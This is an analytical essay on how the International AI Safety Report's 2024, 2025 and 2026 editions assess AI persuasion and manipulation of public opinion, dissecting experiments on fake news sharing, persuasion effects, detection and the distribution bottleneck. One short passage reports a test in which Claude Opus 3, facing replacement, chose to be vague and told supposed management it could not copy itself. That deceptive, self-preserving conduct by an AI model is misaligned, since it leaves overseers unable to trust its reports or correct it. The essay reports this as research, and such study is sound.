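# How the International AI Safety Report assesses AI manipulation of public opinion

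## The Report's origins and its assessments of May 2024 and January 2025

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can reduce them. It began at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the European Union, the United Nations and the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Each has a section on the use of AI to manipulate people, and the sections in the first two deal specifically with public opinion.

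Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, chairs the Report and has ultimate responsibility for it. Sören Mindermann served as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer for the first two editions. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and 96 contributed to the first full report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They include an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the EU and the UN, as well as the OECD for the full report. The panel helped to set the scope and commented on the draft. The British government provided the secretariat but agreed that the scientists should have complete independence over the content. Civil society organisations and companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed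 the first full report before publication.

The Report synthesises existing research but recommends no policies, leaving governments to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. In the interim report, its experts committed to using high-quality sources, meaning original work that describes its methods, states its limitations, treats objections fairly and has influenced the field. They did not require peer review, because the field moves too quickly. Where researchers disagree, the experts record the disagreement without settling it, so phrases like "some experts have argued" appear often in the pages on manipulation.

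The Report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. GPT-4, the model that ran ChatGPT in early 2024, is an example. The Report excludes what the experts call narrow AI, which specialises in one task or a few similar ones. Most of the algorithms that rank social media posts would count as narrow, so the Report does not assess them as a risk in their own right, and they come up only as part of the setting in which AI-written content spreads. The interim report defines disinformation as false information that someone generates or spreads with the deliberate intent to mislead or deceive.

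### The interim report: cheap content, unknown effect

The interim report includes a section called "Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion" among the risks of malicious use, alongside fraud, hacking and the misuse of science. In this section, the experts were more confident about AI's ability to produce convincing content. Several studies had found that people often cannot tell AI-generated text, images, audio and video from human-made material, and AI-generated material costs very little to make. Experiments had also shown that AI-written political messages could shift readers' opinions somewhat. Based on a few early results, including one on belief in conspiracy theories, the experts called persuasion through conversation an underexplored frontier. They saw only limited evidence that personalised messages persuade better than generic ones.

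The experts were far less sure about effects. They reported a belief that political actors had used deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) to defame opponents in several recent national elections. They called the impact potentially significant but said there was little scientific evidence about it. More generally, they found a lack of evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI.

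The experts also described the distribution bottleneck, an argument that recurs in every later discussion of the subject. A campaign needs both content and an audience, and AI makes only the content much cheaper. If an audience was always harder to obtain, cheaper content changes little, since a network of fake accounts that nobody follows gains almost nothing by posting ten times as much. The experts took the argument from a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The contributors thus included proponents of the sceptical position: Narayanan was a senior adviser to both editions, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the second.

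In support, the experts cited research by Michael Hameleers on "cheapfakes", recordings altered by simple means, without general-purpose AI. Some research suggests that these might do as much harm as sophisticated deepfakes. If so, a campaign's success depends less on the quality of a fake than on getting it in front of people. This evidence fits the bottleneck argument but does not establish it. Equal harm from crude and polished fakes would show that polish adds little, but not whether it helps to produce more fakes or a separate version for every audience, both of which AI makes easier.

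The interim report also notes that platforms such as Meta and X use human moderators and labels to limit the reach of suspected disinformation, which adds to the bottleneck in distribution. But their ranking algorithms often favour engagement over accuracy, so a false post that provokes people may spread without its author paying to promote it. In May 2024 the experts could not say whether AI-made falsehoods do spread this way, but they offered new evidence on the question eight months later.

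The bottleneck does not limit one of the harms in the section. As AI-made content becomes common, people may come to trust all information less, and a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, a concept the interim report takes from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney. The tactic does not require a fake, a network of accounts or persuasive text, only a public that knows convincing fakes exist. The interim report presents it as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

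### The first full report: a chain with missing links

The section in the first full report has a shorter title, "Manipulation of public opinion", and replaces the term "disinformation" with "AI-generated fake content", defined as text, audio or images from generative AI that depict people or events falsely in a malicious or deceptive way. Much of the persuasion research in the section does not fit this definition, because it concerns arguments, which can change opinions without containing anything false.

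The experts became more definite about content production. They wrote that earlier campaigns faced a strong trade-off between the quality and quantity of their content, and that AI largely removes it. They cited Micah Musser's estimate that language models can cut the cost of generating content by up to 70% if the model is highly reliable. Under the bottleneck argument, the effect on a campaign's total budget could be much smaller. If writing took up a tenth of the budget, a 70% saving on it would reduce the total by 7%.

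Some of the firmer language in the January 2025 edition rests on little new evidence. In May 2024 the experts wrote that AI-generated text "may already" circulate at scale on social media. In January 2025 they wrote that there is evidence it does. Both statements cite the same 2023 study, by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, of a single AI-powered network of fake accounts. The later edition adds a reported rise in AI-generated news articles, but this concerns news rather than social media.

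The experts stated that there is no scientific consensus about what impact to expect. A diagram of the stages from an initial intent to manipulate public opinion to a potential impact on society shows why. According to its caption, the evidence is strong for the technical ability to create the content but becomes sparse at later stages. The experts cited many studies on creation. They also cited experiments on how the content affects people who read it, but warned that researchers had hardly studied whether the results carry over to the real world. On distribution, they had very little data and reported the disagreement over the bottleneck. For effects on society, they relied mainly on one literature review.

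In the caption, the experts wrote that sparse evidence at the later stages reflects gaps in research and does not prove that campaigns are ineffective. They added that society could be harmed in ways the diagram does not show, such as a general loss of trust in information sources, even if no individual belief measurably changes. The caveat is sound, but a lack of studies is not evidence that campaigns work either. In January 2025, the literature review reported findings about the later stages as well as gaps.

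### The review of 99 articles

According to the first full report, a systematic review found that only eight of 99 studies of fake news tried to measure direct impacts. *Misinformation about fake news* (2023), the review by the criminologists Miró-Llinares and Aguerri, collected 99 frequently cited articles that mentioned the term, but only 42 were empirical studies of the subject. Another 42 were theoretical, and 15 used the words "fake news" without studying it. The proper fraction is therefore eight of 42, or about a fifth. The largest group of empirical studies, at 40%, consisted mainly of proposals for detection algorithms.

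The correction makes the research gap look smaller than it is. Of the eight studies, seven concern the 2016 American presidential election and one concerns the Brexit referendum. The seven American studies drew on browsing histories, social network data and, in one case, a poll, so they mostly measured who saw or shared fake news, and did not measure whether it changed anyone's vote.

The studies consistently found that exposure was small and concentrated among a few people. One estimated that fake news made up 5.9% of each user's news consumption in the month before the election. Another found that the average Twitter user in its sample encountered political fake news ten times that month, about 1.18% of their exposure to political news, and that 1% of the sample consumed 80% of the fake news. The heavy consumers were mainly conservative and read a lot of news of every kind. Miró-Llinares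 and Aguerri concluded that none of the studies establishes a causal link between fake news and the election result.

This is evidence against the more dramatic accounts of 2016. If few people saw the content, it can hardly have changed many minds directly, and this pattern is what the distribution bottleneck predicts. But the evidence is limited, because all eight studies predate modern generative AI and deal with two votes in two countries. Most of them identified fake news by its publisher, using lists compiled by journalists and fact-checkers, and so missed falsehoods that appeared in established media or came from governments. Miró-Llinares and Aguerri were also arguing for a position, since they regard the alarm over fake news as an incipient moral panic and oppose turning it into criminal law. The first full International AI Safety Report concluded that the findings cast doubt on earlier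 claims about elections but do not show that the public resists manipulation well.

### Does AI-written fake news "easily go viral"?

The main new finding on spread since the interim report came from a single experiment. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 American adults twenty short false statements about COVID-19. Ten were human-generated and came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. For the other ten, the researchers asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for an incorrect statement about the disease. For example, one human-generated statement claimed that a booster vaccine contained strains of HIV, and one AI-generated statement claimed that COVID-19 was less deadly than flu. The participants did not know that every statement was false or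 that GPT-4 had written half of them. They rated the accuracy of each statement on a five-point scale and said whether they would share it on social media.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of items that participants rated as accurate | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Would share the item | 11.59% | 11.94% |

On the full accuracy scale, the AI items scored 19.67% lower on average. Willingness to share differed by about a third of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. (The sharing figures exclude "don't know" answers, roughly a tenth of the total.) The first full report inferred from this that fabricated content "can easily go viral", whether a human or an AI produced it. Bashardoust and colleagues had made the slightly weaker claim that there is a risk such content may go viral.

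The experiment does not show this, because it recorded only what people said they would share. The researchers point out that asking participants to post falsehoods on their own accounts would have been highly unethical. A post goes viral when each share leads, on average, to more than one further share. At a sharing rate of 12%, that requires more than eight new readers per share, which many accounts could reach. The figure would therefore support the inference if people shared as readily as they say they would, and if platforms showed each post to enough followers. Both conditions are unconfirmed, and the second is the same problem as the distribution bottleneck.

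The experiment also included no true statements, so there is no way to know whether 12% is a lot. Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere compared true and false content in a later experiment, *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News*. Respondents in 27 European countries each saw four real and four fake headlines about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Humans wrote half of the eight, and AI wrote the other half. Respondents were less likely to consider the fake headlines accurate and less willing to share them, whether humans or AI had written them. This experiment also measured only intentions, but it suggests that being false makes a headline somewhat less likely to spread, which the earlier design could not have shown.

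The first full report also states that nearly 99% of participants in the COVID-19 experiment failed at least once to identify AI-generated fake news, and it repeats the researchers' explanation that language models can mimic the style and content of reputable sources. But the percentage is so high because each participant judged ten AI-generated items. They misjudged 36.3% of them on average, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in ten would be 1 − 0.637¹⁰, or 98.9%, which is the figure the researchers report. The same calculation gives 99.9% for the human-written fake news.

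The comparison between the human and AI statements is more informative, although it was uneven. Fact-checkers tend to pick up claims that are already circulating, so the human statements had in a sense already proved popular, while the AI statements came from one plain request. A propagandist would ask for many versions and keep the best. An earlier study by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues had found the reverse ranking, with false posts by the older model GPT-3 more credible than human ones. The first full report cites that study only on the difficulty of telling AI text from human text, and does not mention that the two results conflict.

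The experiment does support a more modest claim, that credibility seems to have only a weak influence on sharing. Participants were as willing to share the AI statements as the human ones, although they believed the AI statements less. Across all items, the correlation between perceived accuracy and willingness to share was only 0.162. This agrees with the research on cheapfakes and implies that AI gives a campaign more items to post without making each one more likely to be shared.

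### Detection, watermarks and free speech

One precaution is to identify AI-generated content, and both editions describe the available methods as helpful but easy to evade. Some methods check a text for statistical oddities, such as unusual character frequencies or an inconsistent distribution of sentence lengths, while others examine its style or measure its readability. In watermarking, the developer builds an invisible signature into the output so that software can later recognise it. In the interim report, the experts judged that moderately skilled actors can get round all of these methods and that there is probably no perfect way to prevent watermarks from being removed. They thought the measures might still deter unsophisticated actors.

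The January 2025 report described some progress in detection. New detectors analyzed text and images together. When people worked together rather than alone to spot machine-written text, accuracy rose by 6.36% for non-experts and 12.76% for experts, though such teams probably cannot keep up with the volume of content. The report also cited new evidence that detectors can do harm. A study of seven widely used tools found that they often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output, and another study found that fake-news detectors tended to flag AI-written text as fake even when it was true. Labels did not make up for these weaknesses. In one experiment with deepfake videos, a warning raised the share of viewers who spotted the fake from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most warned viewers still missed it.

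Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would solve only part of the problem, because disinformation depends on falsehood and intent, and knowing that a machine wrote something establishes neither. Someone still has to decide what is false and what to do about it, which is where the conflict with free speech begins. The first full report describes platforms' methods of reducing reach, such as moderation, labels and ratings of source credibility, as often relatively effective, but notes concern about their effect on lawful expression. Some governments have gone as far as criminal penalties. Miró-Llinares and Aguerri cite Malaysia, which passed a law in 2018 allowing prison sentences for spreading fake news and repealed it the following year, and Singapore, which also provides for criminal penalties. Against such laws they cite the standard of the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom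 of expression, which requires a state that restricts speech to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. A government would have to show that connection at the stages of the chain where the evidence is weakest. The first full report lists the tension with free speech, along with legal liability, among the challenges for policymakers and, in keeping with its mandate, does not propose a way to resolve it.

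## The 2026 edition on whether AI can change people's minds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) renamed the section "Manipulation of public opinion" to "Influence and manipulation" and widened it to cover any AI-generated content that changes what people believe or do. The section still includes propaganda, but it also includes criminals' use of AI to talk people into sending money or passwords, as well as unintended harms. For instance, companion apps that developers have tuned for engagement can foster emotional dependence, and chatbots can reinforce harmful beliefs through sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

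The experts also discuss AI systems that manipulate people to escape oversight. They illustrate this with a test in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then let it learn that it would be replaced. When a user posing as management asked about a stray copy of the model, Claude Opus 3 reasoned that it should be vague and answered that it could not copy itself.

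The experts define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They say researchers disagree about where to draw the line, so the experts also discuss persuasion that some would call neutral or beneficial.

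Both definitions depend on how honest the persuader is and how much the other person understands, but most of the experiments measure only whether opinions changed. The edition presents its main table as estimates of "manipulation capabilities", yet one row describes a chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories. Another row describes an experiment that comes closer to the definition, in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of an AI whose suggestions favoured one side. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias.

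### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a text or talk to a model, and rate the statement again. Researchers then compare the average final rating with that of a control group that met no persuasion. If the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. Four of the seven experiments in the table show how much the details vary:

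| Experiment | Participants | What the figure counts | AI effect (points) | Human baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Average belief | −16.5 | None |
| Propaganda articles | 8,221 | Share of readers who agree | +21.2 | +23 |
| Conversations about policy | 76,977 | Average agreement | +12 | None |
| Conversations about trivia questions | 1,242 | Belief about the correct answer | +17 | +9 |

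The figures in the AI column can't be read as a ranking, because the same shift in opinion can change an average and a share by very different amounts. If a hundred people all move from 45 to 55 on the scale, the average rises by 10 points and the share above the midpoint goes from 0% to 100%. If they all move from 10 to 40, the average rises by 30 points but the share stays at 0%.

The propaganda figure, 21.2, is the largest of the four and measures the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who agreed with a claim. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. Among Americans who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim. Agreement was 47.4%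 among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions, which is 19.1 points higher than among those who read nothing. The increase rose to 21.2 points after a person removed two of the 18 AI articles because they failed to make the intended point. A propagandist would probably do the same, but the table does not show that the figure depends on this human selection.

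The topics also made persuasion easier. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, and few readers could have had a firm opinion about that before the survey. People are harder to persuade about a policy they have argued over for years, so a 12-point shift on such a policy may be more impressive.

The conspiracy figure comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had GPT-4 argue with participants over three turns about a theory they believed. The effect lasted at least two months. The interim report had described an early version of this work as a reduction of 15–20%, which is yet another unit because it is relative to participants' starting level of belief. For example, a fall of 12 points from an average of 55 is a fall of 22%. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language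 models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, later found that such conversations reduce these beliefs even when people think the AI is a human.

### Model size, training and the number of claims

The policy experiment is the largest in the table and gives the most evidence on why models persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reports three experiments with British adults. Each participant had a written conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

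GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. The +12 in the Report's table appears to be the result for one model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 11.76. The average condition in the study moved opinions by 9.4 points.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. Among these models, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The 2026 edition rounds this to 1.8. If a model moves opinion by 9 points, the estimate implies:

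effect = 9 + 1.8 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

Ten times the compute gives 10.8 points, a hundred times gives 12.6, and a mere doubling adds about half a point.

The formula is a poor guide to commercial models because their developers all post-train them differently. Among those models, the slope was only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the study found no reliable effect of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which used an estimated five and twelve times as much training compute, respectively. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two are thought to be the same scale and differ only in post-training. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3.5-point gain would require almost ninety times as much. The 2026 edition mentions that training on whether users were convinced can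 add to the effect, but it quantifies only the influence of compute, which is the weaker of the two.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They built a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion, and had the persuader draft at least twelve replies per turn and send the one with the best score. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need the largest models or the consent of the companies that run them. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts are similar, so choosing among them helps less.

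Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

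When models made more claims, the claims were also less accurate. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 GPT-4o was only 62% accurate when instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

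Falsehoods do not necessarily persuade better. When the researchers told a Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers a possible explanation: a model that has to produce more and more claims runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material.

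### Personalised messages

The three editions differ on the common fear that AI will tailor each message to its reader. The interim report expressed doubts, which reflected a growing scepticism about targeted messages in general. The first full report did not repeat those doubts, and cited a study of debates in which AI persuaded people more often when it had personal information of the kind found on social media accounts. In the 2026 edition, the experts called the evidence mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or no gain in others.

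The largest of these studies, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, supports the low end. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on personal data that also included age, gender and party. The average gain from personalization was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. This is good evidence that a short profile of someone doesn't make AI much more persuasive. It is weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot could be to someone who has confided in it for months, and the 2026 edition also reports that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways.

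### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

For conversations, the 2026 edition compares AI with people who have no special skill in persuasion. It reports that AI can match experts, but only in writing static text. Later work has overtaken this cautious finding. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments the subject was one of ten British policy questions:

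| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The human debaters chose the ten questions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

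The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers assigned participants to the fast or slow AI at random, this is strong evidence that output affects persuasion. The evidence that the number of claims explains the effect is weaker, since the restriction changed length, speed and content together. But the number of claims also predicted which humans did better, and predicted it more closely than the number of words did.

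AI also raised more money than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. A single conversation months before an election would therefore change little, although nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated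 conversations accumulate.

The setting also favoured the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, but here they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared answers. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on the conversation. The study shows that AI beats experts at written argument with people who are willing to read it, but a friend, a doctor or a politician on a doorstep might still do better.

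### True and false beliefs

The 2026 edition identifies a gap in the evidence on whether AI is equally good at instilling true and false beliefs. If truth had an advantage, easily produced arguments would on balance leave people better informed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found little sign that listeners give truth this advantage. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their conversation partner had lied.

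Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this question directly with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was within the range of chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, and it complied with 97% of the instructions to promote a conspiracy theory.

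Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages do not show. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they heard the correction immediately and from the source that had misled them, and few victims of a real campaign would hear one that way.

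The instructions a developer or user gives the model made a larger difference. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. The drop occurred partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. In the others, it still persuaded people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. This is hardly rational persuasion by the Report's definitions, although a fact-checker checking each claim would find little to object to.

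A fourth experiment compared four leading models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the researchers' instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether AI can change people's minds thus depends on the model. Models that comply can shift the beliefs of uncertain people about equally far in either direction, but the experiments do not show how they would affect firm sceptics.

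In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of participants who would publish a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even though private beliefs had shifted about as much in both cases. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, a campaign that uses AI to convince people of a falsehood cannot rely on them to spread it and still has to reach each new person directly.

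## The 2026 edition on whether manipulation works outside experiments

The experiments start with people who are already reading or typing, and the 2026 edition is much more cautious about what happens outside them. It reports documented cases of AI-driven influence, but little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or that it works better than content written by people. Its heading describes real-world use as "not yet widespread", which is a stronger claim than a shortage of evidence can establish.

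The documented cases include a network of AI-run political accounts on X, a state-backed disinformation campaign and sponsored content in chatbot conversations. According to a study the experts cite, consumers' complaints in the financial industry were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation if AI had written them than if people had. This advantage may not carry over to political posts, because a company has to read its complaints but people can ignore posts from strangers.

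### What OpenAI and Meta reported

The 2026 edition gives two main pieces of evidence. Investigations by AI providers found little sign that people widely shared content from influence operations, and only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. Both sources are narrower than this wording suggests. The investigations come from one company, OpenAI, which published them in its threat reports of October 2024 and June 2025. The 1% figure comes from a December 2024 post by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and covers only Meta's own platforms during that year's elections.

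All three references carry an asterisk, which the Report uses to mark work published by an AI company and preprints where at least half the authors work for one.

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can read what an account asked ChatGPT to write and then look for the result online. But its reports cover only operations that used its models and that it caught, and careful operators are presumably harder to catch. OpenAI has no such records for a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers. The company also looks good if it stops a campaign before anyone notices it. Its reports are decent evidence that the operations it caught by mid-2025 mostly failed to find an audience, but weak evidence about the ones it missed.

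Meta's figure is a share of flagged content, so it depends on what was flagged and whether anyone recognised the AI-made items. People and software both struggle to recognise AI-written text, so the true share may be higher. The figure also does not measure influence, because one fake that millions of people watch can matter more than thousands that nobody opens.

### The same edition's table of cyber threats

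A few pages later, a table in the section on cyberattacks seems to suggest otherwise. It shows how each threat changed between 2024 and 2025 and how likely it is that AI contributed. For influence operations, the trend is given as "sustained high levels", the use of AI in real operations is listed as confirmed, and AI is rated likely to have contributed. For phishing and deepfakes, the rating is "very likely".

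The evidence in the influence row is thinner than in some of the others. The data theft row includes counts, such as a 92.7% rise in the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families, while the influence row has only quotations. The quotation supporting the trend is a forecast by the American intelligence community that such activities will continue and almost certainly grow, and those on AI use come from Microsoft, OpenAI and the EU's diplomatic service.

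Both passages can be true, because the table covers what operators do and the section on manipulation mainly covers what they achieve. Operators will use AI to write posts if it saves them money, even if hardly anyone reads the posts. The heading's "not yet widespread" is harder to reconcile with the table, where Microsoft reports that AI in influence operations "has picked up aggressively". AI use may well be common among operators while successful manipulation remains rare, or at least unmeasured.

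### Why a laboratory effect may shrink

The 2026 edition gives three reasons why manipulation might be harder in practice than in experiments. First, manipulative content is difficult to distribute. Second, people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in a survey, so they should be slower to change their minds. Third, people hear competing messages, which may limit the effect of any single source.

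Only the first of these reasons rests on a direct test with members of the public. For the second, the experts cite a book by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are less gullible than commonly thought. The caution about public posts that Costello and colleagues observed fits this argument, although their participants' private beliefs did shift. For the third, the experts cite an experiment in which AI models argued for opposing answers, and judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. This result is encouraging, but voters rarely hear both sides equally.

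### The Yale field test

This test drew new attention in August 2026, when the journal *Science* ran a feature on AI persuasion. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of the feature, Yale researchers showed 8,000 people an ad offering a dollar to talk about politics with an AI, and only 73 had a conversation of at least two turns. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had published the study in May 2025 as *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which is the source the 2026 edition cites on distribution costs.

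The researchers began with two survey experiments. In the first, some of the 5,198 participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. Both the conversation and the video raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model argued about three different issues and did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

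Then the researchers tried to find an audience. Their paid advertisement reached 8,253 users of Meta's platforms, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. If those 73 people shifted by 12 points, as in the large British experiment on policy issues, the average across everyone reached would be:

average shift = share who talk × shift among those who talk = (73 ÷ 8,253) × 12 ≈ 0.11 points

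That is about a hundredth of the laboratory effect. With the 5 points that remained after a month, the average would be 0.04. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that the 73 changed their minds as much as the survey participants did. The transcripts suggested that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. The advertisement also came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign.

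The cost figures show the bottleneck even more plainly. The researchers counted a lasting 5-point shift as one vote for every twenty conversations, although a change of opinion on college fees is not a vote:

| How the researchers reached people | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
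| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so almost 99% of the cost in the first row came from finding people for it to talk to.

Chatbots look cheaper than ordinary advertisements in the table, but this result depends on how the researchers discounted survey effects. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's survey effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, an ordinary advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, less than any chatbot in the table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. They estimate that showing the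 paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

### The debate after the 2026 edition

As the laboratory results grew stronger, several writers asked why they seemed to have so little effect outside the laboratory. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the difficult one in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He co-wrote one of the two overviews that the 2026 edition cites when it says evidence is lacking, so his article restates the edition's view more than it independently confirms it. According to Huxiu, the feature in *Science* quoted other doubters, including the sociologist Robb Willer. He thinks people may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade them, so even an AI 50% better than a human would gain little in absolute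 terms.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a test of AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. A late swing caused by AI advertising should have helped them, but polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one such campaign, 1.7% of the voters replied, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

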